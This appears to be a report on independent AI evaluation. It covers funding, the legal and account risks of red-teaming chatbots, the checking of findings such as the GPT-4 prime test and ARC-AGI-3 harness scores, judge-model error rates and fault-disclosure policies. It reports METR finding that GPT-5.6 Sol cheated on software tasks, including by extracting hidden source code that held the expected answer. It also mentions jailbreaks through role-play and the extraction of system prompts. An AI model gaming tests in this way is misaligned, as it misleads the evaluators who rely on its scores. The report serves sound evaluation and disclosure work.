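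Developers that rent computing from cloud companies may record much of the cost as an operating expense, so under the formula they would pay less than a rival that builds its own data centres, even if their models were just as risky. Companies also build data centres for several purposes, so they could dispute how much of the spending counts.

Developers would also have influence over the fund. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the developers' Frontier Model Forum should bring the founders together and provide the first money. A voluntary contributor can threaten to leave if it dislikes the results. A compulsory levy would remove that threat, but it would need legislation. The fund would not by itself give evaluators access to the models. Its entry requirements, which include a record of red-teaming and strong internal security, could also exclude the individuals and new groups that most need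 support.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly to place evaluators inside the company because it considers the work urgent, but it said in its announcement that long-term funding "should come from pooled or government sources", according to CNBC. METR and other non-profits are discussing a trial with Anthropic that they would pay for themselves. This would avoid a fee from the developer, but only organisations with rich donors can afford it.

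Donor funding has problems too. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and includes many people who worry about catastrophic AI. METR says it relies on a wide range of donors and refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies. Government funding would reduce evaluators' reliance on both donors and developers, but a ministry can also cancel a grant or favour subjects that suit its policy.

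Fathom, the non-profit that Andrew Freedman heads, proposes that governments license evaluators to check whether companies meet safety criteria. Freedman told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could depend on the large developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". Evaluators that can lose their licence have a reason to resist pressure from clients. But if developers still choose and pay their evaluators, the regulator has to be able to recognise a lenient test.

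## Can evaluators be banned or sued for testing a model?

Companies have banned people, sometimes repeatedly, for testing their models. Testers also fear lawsuits and prosecutions, but so far these have mostly not happened. The risk depends on which rule a tester might break, because a company can close an account itself, while legal action has to involve a court or the state.

### What testers agree to when they open an account

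Every customer accepts the company's terms of service, a contract that usually includes a policy on forbidden uses. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individual users of ChatGPT outside Europe, forbid customers to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations we put on our Services". OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* contain the same ban, and neither ban has an exception for research. A tester who disguises a forbidden request as role-play to see whether ChatGPT will answer it is trying to bypass these protections.

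Other clauses prohibit some tests that involve no forbidden request. Customers may not "automatically or programmatically" extract output, so a team that uses a script to send 300 harmless prompts through the ChatGPT website breaks the terms. The API is meant for programs and has separate business terms. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) require customers to use the API as its documentation describes, and have no clause for researchers either. ChatGPT users must also register with accurate information, which would be a problem for anyone repeating the Center for Countering Digital Hate's test with invented 13-year-olds.

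*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) compared other developers' rules and found them similar. Anthropic disallowed "adversarial testing". Midjourney, which sells an image generator, warned customers that if they deliberately infringed copyright and this cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Meta and Anthropic promised some protection to people looking for security flaws, but reserved "final and sole discretion for whether you are acting in good faith".

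### Who has lost an account?

Longpre and colleagues knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended researchers' accounts, with Midjourney doing so most often. They withheld most details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so others can't check what led to each suspension.

The best-documented case is Reid Southen's. Southen, an artist and a co-author of the paper, showed that Midjourney could produce close copies of existing images. Midjourney banned him twice. He opened two more accounts to finish the work and lost those too, without a refund. Longpre and colleagues say such bans cost hundreds of dollars and that Midjourney also blocked credit cards and email addresses.

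Enforcement is uneven. One team that tried to get chatbots to break their rules had to leave Baidu's Ernie out of its main experiment because repeated failed attempts led to suspension. The same team reported no trouble testing OpenAI's, Google's and Microsoft's chatbots. Longpre and colleagues describe OpenAI's enforcement as often lax, but the company's terms let it enforce a rule later even if it hasn't done so before. OpenAI can also close an account if it decides the customer's use "could cause risk or harm to OpenAI, our users, or anyone else". The customer can appeal to OpenAI's support team.

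Uneven enforcement can also distort the evidence. Longpre and colleagues found that most outside testing focused on OpenAI's models and on Meta's Llama, which researchers can download and run without an account. The number of faults outsiders have published is therefore a poor guide to which company's model is safest.

### Contracts, computer misuse and illegal content

A company could sue a tester for breach of contract. OpenAI's terms send most disputes to private arbitration unless the customer opts out within 30 days of opening the account, though OpenAI can still ask a court to stop "unauthorized use or abuse". An organisation that breaks the terms must also cover OpenAI's costs if someone else sues OpenAI because of the breach. This could ruin a small non-profit, but so far it is only a fear. Midjourney added a threat of "legal action" to its terms after Southen's first results, but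 addressed it to customers in general.

Computer-misuse law is harder to assess. Under the American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorisation can be sued, and in some cases prosecuted. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that applying the act to attacks on AI models is legally complicated. A paying customer plainly has permission to send prompts, but a company might argue that this permission doesn't cover prompts its terms forbid.

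In 2022 the US Department of Justice told prosecutors to decline cases against good-faith security researchers. The policy doesn't give anyone a right they can enforce in court, according to *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) by disclose.io, a project that promotes rules for reporting security flaws. It also doesn't stop a company from suing, and because it concerns security flaws, it may not cover a study of racial bias.

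In the closest AI example that Longpre and colleagues give, the developer was the one being sued. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, and OpenAI sought to have the case dismissed, alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. A newsroom that plans to use a model's answers as evidence against its developer should expect the same accusation.

Developers can promise not to sue testers, but they can't exempt them from criminal law. In some jurisdictions it is a crime to knowingly generate certain content, particularly images and video, even to test a safeguard. A researcher checking whether an image generator still produced sexual images of children, for example, would have to try to make one. Longpre and colleagues therefore ask governments for guidelines and, where appropriate, legal protection for testers who do this work responsibly.

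### The copyright exemption that testers asked for

The most detailed official answer so far comes from copyright law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law, forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as DVD encryption. AI products contain copyrighted software, so testers worried that getting past a chatbot's filters might violate Section 1201.

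The Copyright Office considers temporary exemptions every three years, and one already covered good-faith security research. In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for another to allow research on bias in generative AI. His supporters included academics, the Hacking Policy Council and HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounty programmes. They wanted the exemption to cover other harmful output too. Opponents included the organisations behind DVD and Blu-ray copy protection, which feared it would extend to any disc player containing AI.

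The Office rejected the request in October 2024. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) accepts that the research is valuable and probably doesn't infringe copyright, but concludes that section 1201 isn't what stands in its way. The Office went through the techniques that testers had described:

- A banned tester who opens a new account still enters a valid password, which most district courts that have considered the question don't treat as circumvention.
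- A tester who hits a limit on requests and waits before sending more is complying with the limit.
- A jailbreak prompt, meaning one worded to get past a model's safeguards, goes through the same filters as any other prompt. Those filters also let through an almost endless variety of other prompts, so they don't control access to a copyrighted work.

The Office also wanted evidence that section 1201 had stopped someone's research, and the petitioners offered no specific example. Southen had finished his project without facing a claim under section 1201. An exemption wouldn't have restored his accounts, because Midjourney closed them under its own terms. The Office also worried that exempting these techniques would imply that they had previously been illegal. Suzy Wilson, an official there, said the denial was not a judgement on the research itself, which "simply is not within the scope of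 1201", according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the Copyright Office on exemptions, agreed with the Office about accounts and limits on requests. It gave more weight than the Office did to researchers' statements that the law deterred them. But it thought using a jailbreak prompt to extract a product's hidden system prompt would be circumvention, so a tester who tries to do this faces more legal uncertainty than one who tries to get a forbidden answer.

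Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra, in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, argue that testers can cite the U.S. Copyright Office's reasoning if a company threatens them under section 1201. This helps, but it protects them less than an exemption would. The Office based its view on the techniques in the record, and a researcher who broke encryption or hacked a login to study bias could still violate section 1201. The Office took petitions for the next round of exemptions until 24 August 2026, and any exemptions it renews will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

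### Two kinds of safe harbour

Companies can remove obstacles that come from their own terms, as Longpre and colleagues proposed in March 2024 after comparing the published policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification when they enforced their rules, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney appeared to have an appeals process. The researchers also drew on informal conversations with colleagues, and they warn that uncertainty about repercussions gives testers a reason to choose milder tests. They acknowledge that these conversations left out anyone who was too worried to start testing.

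Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues' blog post *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, which announced the accompanying open letter, reports that hundreds of researchers, practitioners and advocates signed it. The signatories asked for two promises.

Under a legal safe harbour, the company promises not to sue good-faith testers. It agrees to treat their testing as authorised under the CFAA, to make no claim under the DMCA, and to waive any of its terms that would forbid the test. A technical safe harbour protects testers' accounts. The company promises to make reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith testers, to give them a transparent appeal, and to restore their accounts if it suspends them by mistake. It also promises not to restrict research merely because the results might hurt its interests. Southen needed the technical safe harbour more than the legal one, since Midjourney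 stopped him without going to court.

In return, testers would have to stay within the systems the company has opened to testing, report faults promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They couldn't deliberately access other people's data. If they came across some by accident, they would have to stop, report it and delete their copies.

The legal promise doesn't depend on who the tester is, and nobody has to approve the test in advance. If a dispute arises, the tester has to show that the work followed the rules, in court if necessary. A record of prompts, dates and reports to the company would help a lot. The promise can therefore cover hobbyists and journalists, whom the companies' credit programmes often exclude, but they can't be sure they are protected until someone has judged the case.

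Decisions about researchers' accounts need to be quicker. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or non-profits could vet researchers and give them access through the organisation's API keys. The organisation would be responsible for any misuse. Companies that didn't want to delegate vetting could instead commit to an appeals process, ideally with independent reviewers.

### Would criminals claim the same protection?

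A fraudster caught trying to bypass a company's safeguards could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues reply that this claim would fail because protection depends on what people did, not what they call themselves. Someone who broke the law or never reported the flaw they found would have no defence if the company sued.

This works well for lawsuits, which leave time to examine the evidence, but less well for account suspensions. If a customer repeatedly asks how to make a nerve agent, the company has to decide at once whether to cut off access, because a later finding of bad faith can't take back an answer the customer has already received. A patient criminal could also report the fault after using it. Longpre and colleagues concede that telling researchers from malicious users is the main difficulty with a technical safe harbour. Vetting researchers in advance reduces the problem,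 but it brings back the gatekeeping that the proposal was meant to end.

### What companies and legislators have done since

After reading a draft of the paper, and before its publication, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues found the scope ambiguous. The word "academic" could exclude a journalist, for instance. Cohere allowed stress tests and adversarial attacks on its API if testers disclosed what they found, but made no explicit legal promise.

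In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) announced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text that organisations can use to authorise and protect people who test their AI systems. Its older safe harbour covered security research. According to CyberScoop, the new one also covers AI safety and unintended behaviour and output, the gap Longpre and colleagues had identified. *Safe Harbor*, HackerOne's guide to the older version, excludes research done for extortion and refers both sides to common practice in security research if they disagree about good faith. That is better for testers than letting the organisation alone decide. But the new text helps only those who test the products of organisations that adopt it.

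Legislators have done less to protect independent testers. In June 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) proposed such protection to the US government. As of August 2026, disclose.io had examined ten state bills on advanced AI, and none protected independent testers. Four of the bills had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. Where the bills mention "good faith", they refer to developers' statements or to employees who report wrongdoing. California's law took effect in January 2026 without the safe harbours that the state's expert report had recommended the year before. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, also lacks a safe harbour and could override some of the state laws.

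These laws might even make testing harder. They require large developers to plan for catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks, and disclose.io argues that a cautious developer would respond by blocking more requests that look like hacking. It calls this an inference, since no statute requires such filters. In voluntary draft guidance from 2025, NIST, the American standards agency, recommends a safe harbour for outside safety researchers. It also suggests giving "verified organizations" early access to models that can find software flaws, which would leave researchers without an institution waiting longer for access.

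### Which tests are covered today?

Protection is strongest for conventional security research. OpenAI, for example, invites good-faith hackers to report flaws in its systems and pays some of them. The table shows how far American law and the companies' promises protect other kinds of testing.

| Kind of test | Risk to the account | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks and other permitted prompts, through the API | Low if the tester follows the documentation | Little need for special protection |
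| Searching for security flaws, such as a way into other users' accounts | Lower where the company runs a bug bounty and the tester keeps to its rules | Exemption from section 1201, a policy against federal prosecution, and some companies' promises not to sue |
| Jailbreak prompts that seek forbidden text | The company can close the account unless it has promised otherwise | Section 1201 probably doesn't apply; claims under contract or the CFAA remain possible |
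| Any test of an open-weight model on the tester's own computer | None | The model's licence still applies |
| Breaking encryption or a login to study bias | High | Section 1201 may apply, and the security exemption may not cover the research |
| Generating illegal images | High | Possible prosecution, which no company can waive |

A developer that admits evaluators under the European code of practice also promises not to retaliate against them. A journalist who tries jailbreak prompts from an ordinary account usually has no such promise and has to hope the company will tolerate the test.

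## How can others tell whether a small team's finding is right?

In July 2023, three researchers reported in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) that OpenAI's GPT-4 had almost lost the ability to recognise prime numbers. They compared two dated versions of the model that OpenAI sold through its API, asking each 500 questions such as whether 17077 is prime. The March version answered 97.6% correctly and the June version 2.4%. Many users already suspected that OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse to save money, and some took the paper as proof. Journalists asked in headlines whether ChatGPT was getting dumber, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

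But all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answers yes would score 100% and one that always answers no would score zero, whether or not either can do the arithmetic. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor tested the same models on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed prime, and the June version nearly always guessed composite. The March version would list the divisors it needed to try but, without trying them, conclude that none worked.

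Chen and colleagues revised the paper, adding 500 composite numbers drawn at random from between 1,000 and 20,000. On the enlarged set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while the older GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June GPT-4 labeled 98.7% of all the numbers composite (the paper misprints this figure as 99.7%), so it was right about half the time.

The March version's 84% may also overstate its ability. About two-thirds of the composite numbers in that range end in an even digit or a 5. A model that rejected those and called everything else prime would score about 84% without trying any other divisor. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with a factor below 30 to rule out such shortcuts. Chen and colleagues read eight of the March version's answers and found the reasoning mostly sound, with seven correct conclusions. But they also found that it had wrongly treated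 4323 as not divisible by 3. The revised score therefore doesn't settle whether GPT-4 could ever test for primes.

The change in behaviour is much better established. Chen and colleagues told the models to think step by step. The March version wrote out its steps, but the June version did not, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced this. In another task, the models had to count the "happy" numbers in a short interval. (A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1.) GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%. Giving the same answer every time is unlikely to explain the higher score, because the correct count ranged from 0 to 4.

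A business that relied on the old prompt would have had a problem in June, but the paper doesn't show that GPT-4 had become less capable. Zou told Scientific American that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

### Does the test measure what it claims?

Narayanan and Kapoor say the confusion comes from failing to separate capability from behaviour. A model may have an ability but not show it in response to a particular prompt. Companies can change behaviour cheaply with further training, so a prompt that stops working is weak evidence that the model has lost the ability.

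The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start and to explain why the chosen tasks measure it. Readers can check more quickly by working out what a model with no skill would score. Always answering "yes" scored 100% on the first version of the prime test and 50% on the revised version, where guessing from the last digit scored 84%.

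The paper's original coding test had a similar problem. It counted an answer as a success only if all of it ran as a program. The June version of GPT-4 had started adding text around its code, so its answers failed even when the code was fine. The test is reasonable for someone who feeds the answers straight into other software, but it is a poor measure of programming skill. The revised paper also requires the code to pass tests of whether it works correctly.

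### Is the harness sound?

A fault in the test harness can make a capable model score poorly. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize foundation, puts agents into unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions and scores them partly on how few moves they need compared with people. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) disputed the low scores of the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters.

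OpenAI reran the public games, keeping the model's reasoning and summarising older messages. The model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but others can check its claim because ARC Prize has published games, logs and its testing software.

ARC Prize then tested OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, in two ways. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the hidden reasoning and summarises long conversations, using OpenAI's own features. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, gives the score and cost at each level of reasoning effort.

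| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness (nearest $1,000) | Cost, Provider Adapter (nearest $1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
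| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

The choice of harness mattered more than the reasoning setting. Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness with maximum effort, and the higher-scoring runs also cost less.

Both sets of scores can be right because they measure different things. ARC Prize wants to compare models under identical, minimal conditions, and thinks a truly general AI should be able to solve the games that way. A customer who will use OpenAI's own tools may care more about the Provider Adapter score. ARC Prize now publishes and labels both.

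Reports of a score can easily leave out the labels. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score" and doesn't name the harness in that sentence. Many reports then compared that score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different harness, the Standard one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet's own launch coverage made this mistake. The improvement is still large when both models use the Standard harness, where Astra's 62.7% is eight times Sol's score.

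### Is the scoring right?

Evaluators can agree about everything a model did and still disagree about its score. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

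METR normally counts attempts that involve cheating as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting them as successes raised it above 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, but the interval widened to between 13 and 11,400 hours because several of the most informative long tasks then had no results.

More attempts would narrow these intervals but wouldn't show how to score the cheating. Counting it as failure makes sense for an employer who needs working software, but it may understate what the model can do, since a model that takes a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task honestly. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It based its judgment that Sol was not far beyond other leading models partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it, so this conclusion is less independent than the test was meant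 to be.

METR published all three results, so readers can see how much the outcome depends on the rule. A small team can likewise publish its results with disputed answers counted as passes and then as failures, which shows whether the dispute affects the conclusion.

### When another model marks the answers

Many teams use a language model to mark answers because people are slower and cost more. Such a judge makes two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of truly harmful answers that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless answers that it correctly passes. If the true rate of harmful answers is *p*, the judge will report a rate of

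*q* = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity).

Suppose 2% of a chatbot's answers are harmful, and the judge has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The reported rate is

0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.067,

or 6.7%, more than three times the truth. In 1,000 answers, the judge flags 18 of the 20 harmful ones and 49 of the 980 harmless ones. Nearly three-quarters of its flags are false alarms, even though it is right about 95% of the time.

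Using the same judge for every model doesn't solve the problem. If a rival chatbot gives harmful answers 4% of the time, the judge reports 8.4%. The rival gives harmful answers twice as often, but its published rate is only a quarter higher.

A team that knows the judge's error rates can work backwards:

*p* = (*q* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.067 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 0.02.

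To estimate those error rates, people have to label some answers by hand and compare their labels with the judge's. This takes many labels when faults are rare, because a small error in the estimated specificity then changes the corrected rate a lot. The corrected rate would be 0.8% if the specificity were 94%, and 3.1% if it were 96%. Estimating the specificity to within one point takes about 1,800 hand-labelled harmless answers.

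Checking the judge's flags directly usually takes less work. The team would read all 67 flagged answers and find the 18 harmful ones, then read a random 200 of the 933 unflagged answers to look for misses. If it found none, then by the rule of three, less than about 1.5% of the unflagged answers, or 14, would be harmful. The rate of harmful answers in the whole set would then be between 1.8% and about 3.2%, after 267 labels.

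The network's guide also mentions prediction-powered inference, which corrects the judge's average using a random hand-labelled sample:

corrected rate = judge's rate on all answers + average of (human label − judge's label) in the sample.

A harmful answer counts as 1 and a harmless one as 0. The correction works well when the judge mostly agrees with people, but it works badly with the judge in this example. With a sample of 500 answers, the correction would have a margin of error of about 1.9 percentage points, compared with about 1.2 for ignoring the judge and counting the harmful answers in those 500.

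People who label answers also make mistakes, so two people can label the same answers separately and report how often they agree. The answer key can be wrong too. Researchers at Princeton University found that a customer-service benchmark's key penalised some agents for tasks they had completed correctly, which made those agents look overconfident. When the researchers removed the tasks with known marking errors, almost every agent's predictions of its own success proved more accurate than they had first appeared.

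### Does the result repeat, and does it hold for other prompts and dates?

Repeating a test on the same version of a model shows how much of the result was luck. The Princeton researchers ran each task five times with 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and often got different outcomes from the same agent under identical conditions. Customers can't plan around failures that change from run to run the way they can avoid giving an agent tasks it always fails.

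Changing the wording can matter as much. The Princeton agents often coped when a tool timed out or returned garbled data, yet some failed when the same request was worded differently. In the prime test, most of GPT-4's apparent decline came from the step-by-step instruction, which had helped the March version a great deal but did not help the June version. With the instruction, accuracy fell by 33 points between March and June. When Chen and colleagues simply asked for a yes or no, it fell by less than 9 points, from 59.6% to 51.0%.

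A team that tries only one prompt can't tell whether a new model is worse or needs different instructions. It can check with little work by rewording a sample of the questions in two or three ways. The team also needs to state the test date and exact model version, since answers collected in 2023 don't describe any later model.

### What the reporting guides ask for

Readers can make these checks only if the team publishes enough to work with. Government bodies issued several voluntary guides in 2026 on what that should include. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the American draft, AI 800-2. The international network followed in July, and Canada's industry department added a shorter note, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*

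| Guide | What it asks testers to keep or report | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft, January 2026) | Uncertainty, results for individual questions as well as averages, and claims with suitable qualifications; it treats releasing transcripts as an emerging practice | Automated benchmarks, for models and agents |
| International network (July 2026) | Full logs from the model and any automated judge, the model version and provider, all settings, the exact version of the code, and each change made while tuning | Automated tests, mainly of capability; doesn't cover how to interpret results |
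| Canada's note | The purpose of the test, the method, the model's settings, confidence intervals, conflicts of interest, and how far people checked automated marking | Evaluations in general, including what to withhold |

The network's list would help someone rerun a test, while Canada's would help a reader decide whether the test was relevant and whether the tester had a reason to favour one result. A companion document from NIST, AI 800-3, describes a statistical method that in many cases measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

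Canada's note also advises testers not to publish prompts that get past a model's safeguards, or questions containing details of dangerous weapons. They can instead share these with the developer or a government institute, and describe publicly how they built and checked the test. Testers may also need to hold back ordinary questions to keep them out of training data. ISED thinks a team would have to withhold a large share to reduce that risk much, because developers can generate similar questions from the published ones.

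If Chen and colleagues had kept their 500 numbers private, nobody else could have noticed that the numbers were all prime. The network's members agreed that evaluations should in principle be repeatable, but the network's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists what to share and how flexible reporting templates should be among its open questions.

Most of this takes little work for a small team testing something harmless. The software already has the prompts, answers, dates and settings, so the team only has to save and publish them. A team that tests jailbreaks has more work, because it has to decide what each audience can safely see.

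### What testers actually publish

Public records fall far short of the guides. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined results from leaderboards, testing software and volunteers into one database. It covers 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, with 101,843 results according to the paper's abstract and 101,955 according to its main text.

The researchers checked whether each combination of model, benchmark and measure came with the basic settings needed to run it again. For an ordinary benchmark, they required only the temperature and the maximum length of an answer. For agent tests, they also required settings such as the harness and the limits on each attempt. At least one required setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations. The limits were missing for every agent test, although a limit on steps or spending can decide whether an agent finishes.

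For 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them on average. Descriptions of the benchmarks were also incomplete, with the typical one containing 10.7% of the information that the researchers looked for.

These percentages cover only what reached the database. A setting reported in a paper's appendix would count as missing if the software that collected the results didn't pick it up, so testers may have disclosed somewhat more than the percentages indicate. But a reader who starts from a leaderboard would still have to find that appendix.

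Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a score from only one party. They also found 181 cases in which several organisations had reported the same measure, and the scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 94 of them (51.9%).

That doesn't mean half of all published scores are wrong, because the 181 cases are a tiny and possibly unusual part of the database, and the threshold doesn't account for chance. If a model's answers varied as much as in Miller's example, two runs on the same 100 questions would differ by more than 5 points about a third of the time. Different settings could explain many of the other gaps, but so few settings are recorded that readers often can't tell.

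### Repeating a test on a model that has changed

Narayanan and Kapoor note that OpenAI kept dated versions of its models available for only a few months before requiring customers to switch versions. After that, nobody outside the company could run the same prompts on the same model.

Other people can still mark the saved answers again. This would catch a faulty judge, a wrong formula or a test made up entirely of primes, and it costs almost nothing in API fees. Re-marking can't show whether the model would have answered differently on another day, or whether the team left out inconvenient runs.

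They can also repeat the method on the current model. A similar result strengthens the original finding, particularly if the new team wrote its own prompts. A different result is harder to interpret, because the company may have fixed the fault since. The share of Grok's images showing people in minimal attire fell sharply within two weeks in January 2026, so someone who first looked at the end of that month could have found few such images even if the earlier counts were right.

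Including an open-weight model in the original test makes later comparisons more informative. Its weights don't change, so another team can run the same model years later. If its score is the same but the score of a closed model tested alongside it has changed, the company's product has probably changed. If both scores have changed, the new team should first suspect its own harness. Both teams need to run the open model with the same settings and number format.

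### Peer review, open transcripts and reputation

Peer reviewers can require a missing control, such as composite numbers in a test of primes, before a journal or conference accepts a paper. But they usually don't rerun the study, and their review can come too late. The ChatGPT study made headlines before anyone had peer-reviewed it. Long afterward, a later version, Chen, Zaharia and Zou's *Analyzing ChatGPT’s Behavior Shifts Over Time*, appeared at the NeurIPS conference with two of the original tasks and the corrected scores.

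Open data made this finding easier to check. Narayanan and Kapoor thanked Chen and colleagues for making the experiments easy to reproduce. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Experiencing Decreased Performance with ChatGPT-4*, a user went through the released answers and found errors in the reasoning even where the final answer was right. The user also complained that the team had released no code or system prompts. The revised paper links to the analysis code and says the team used the default system prompt.

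Transcripts can also reveal faults that don't show up in a score. The Princeton researchers used a language model to check customer-service agents' transcripts against a set of rules and quote the evidence for each violation. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common problem across all the models. An outsider can check each quoted violation by reading that part of the transcript.

Reputation matters most when the evidence has to stay private. ARC Prize's headline scores for Astra come from games it doesn't fully publish, so readers depend on its record and its published testing rules. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol drew on confidential information, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could have blocked any that relied on non-public information. It warns the public not to treat the evaluation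 as formal oversight.

An evaluator with a good record has more to lose from a careless or dishonest report, but could still have used a faulty judge to grade the model's answers. A new team can make up for much of its lack of a record by publishing those answers and its grading code, so that anyone who doubts the result can check it within hours.

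## How are findings reported, and what do they change?

A team with a sound finding still has to get it to someone who can act on it. The table compares the main ways to do that.

| Channel | Speed | Who checks the finding | Who hears of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private report to the developer | A fix can take months, and some companies never reply | The developer's staff | The developer alone, unless the tester publishes later |
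| Bug bounty | Similar, though some programmes promise a reply by a set date | Staff of the company or of the bounty platform | The developer, and sometimes the public after a fix |
| Preprint | Days | Nobody beforehand; any reader afterwards | Researchers and specialist journalists |
| Blog or social media post | Minutes | Nobody beforehand | A handful of people or millions, including some who would exploit the fault |
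| Press | Days to months | Reporters and editors, who normally ask the company to comment | The general public, investors and politicians |
| Regulator | Questions within days in an urgent case, but a decision can take years | Officials, who may be able to demand internal documents | The company, and the public if the regulator announces a case |

Testers often report a finding in more than one way. Security researchers usually report privately and publish later, while a complaint on social media may reach the press within hours. In 2020, users noticed that Twitter's automatic image cropping often favoured white faces over Black ones, and posted their own experiments. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) lists this among a few cases where public concern led to improvement. Twitter later offered a bounty for finding bias in the cropping tool.

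Most such posts have little effect unless others take them up. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025), a study of responses to harm from AI, found that the influence of public complaints often depends on support from journalists and campaigners. According to *AI auditing* (2024), academic audits tend to bring the most visible changes when they name the company and attract attention from news outlets, activists or regulators. Publicity may not be the only cause of these changes, since a striking result is more likely both to make the news and to worry the company.

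### What companies agree to hear about

To report a fault privately, an evaluator needs a channel to the company. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products and found no public way to report a fault at 96 of them (36%). Another 40% paid bounties, 16% accepted reports without paying, and 8% gave only a contact address. Among companies that make the models themselves, only 8% lacked a channel.

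Just 48 of the 264 mentioned AI faults in their policies. The researchers counted how often those policies accepted or excluded each kind.

| Fault | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data the user shouldn't see | 9 | 0 |
| Copying the model through its answers | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (hidden instructions in material the model reads) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
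| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Made-up facts | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but companies seem much more willing to accept reports of faults that threaten customer data or company trade secrets than reports of faults in what a model writes. Google says it excludes jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent fully. The first reason is fair if someone gets a chatbot to swear, but weak if the answer helps the user hurt somebody else. Piao and colleagues also examined 320 public incidents and found that most concerned content safety, which these policies cover least reliably.

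A company may still read reports that its policy excludes. Google sends some abuse reports to a separate programme, and Anthropic has run an invitation-only bounty for faults in its models' safeguards. A company with a generous policy might not respond to the reports it receives.

### Why AI flaws fit software disclosure badly

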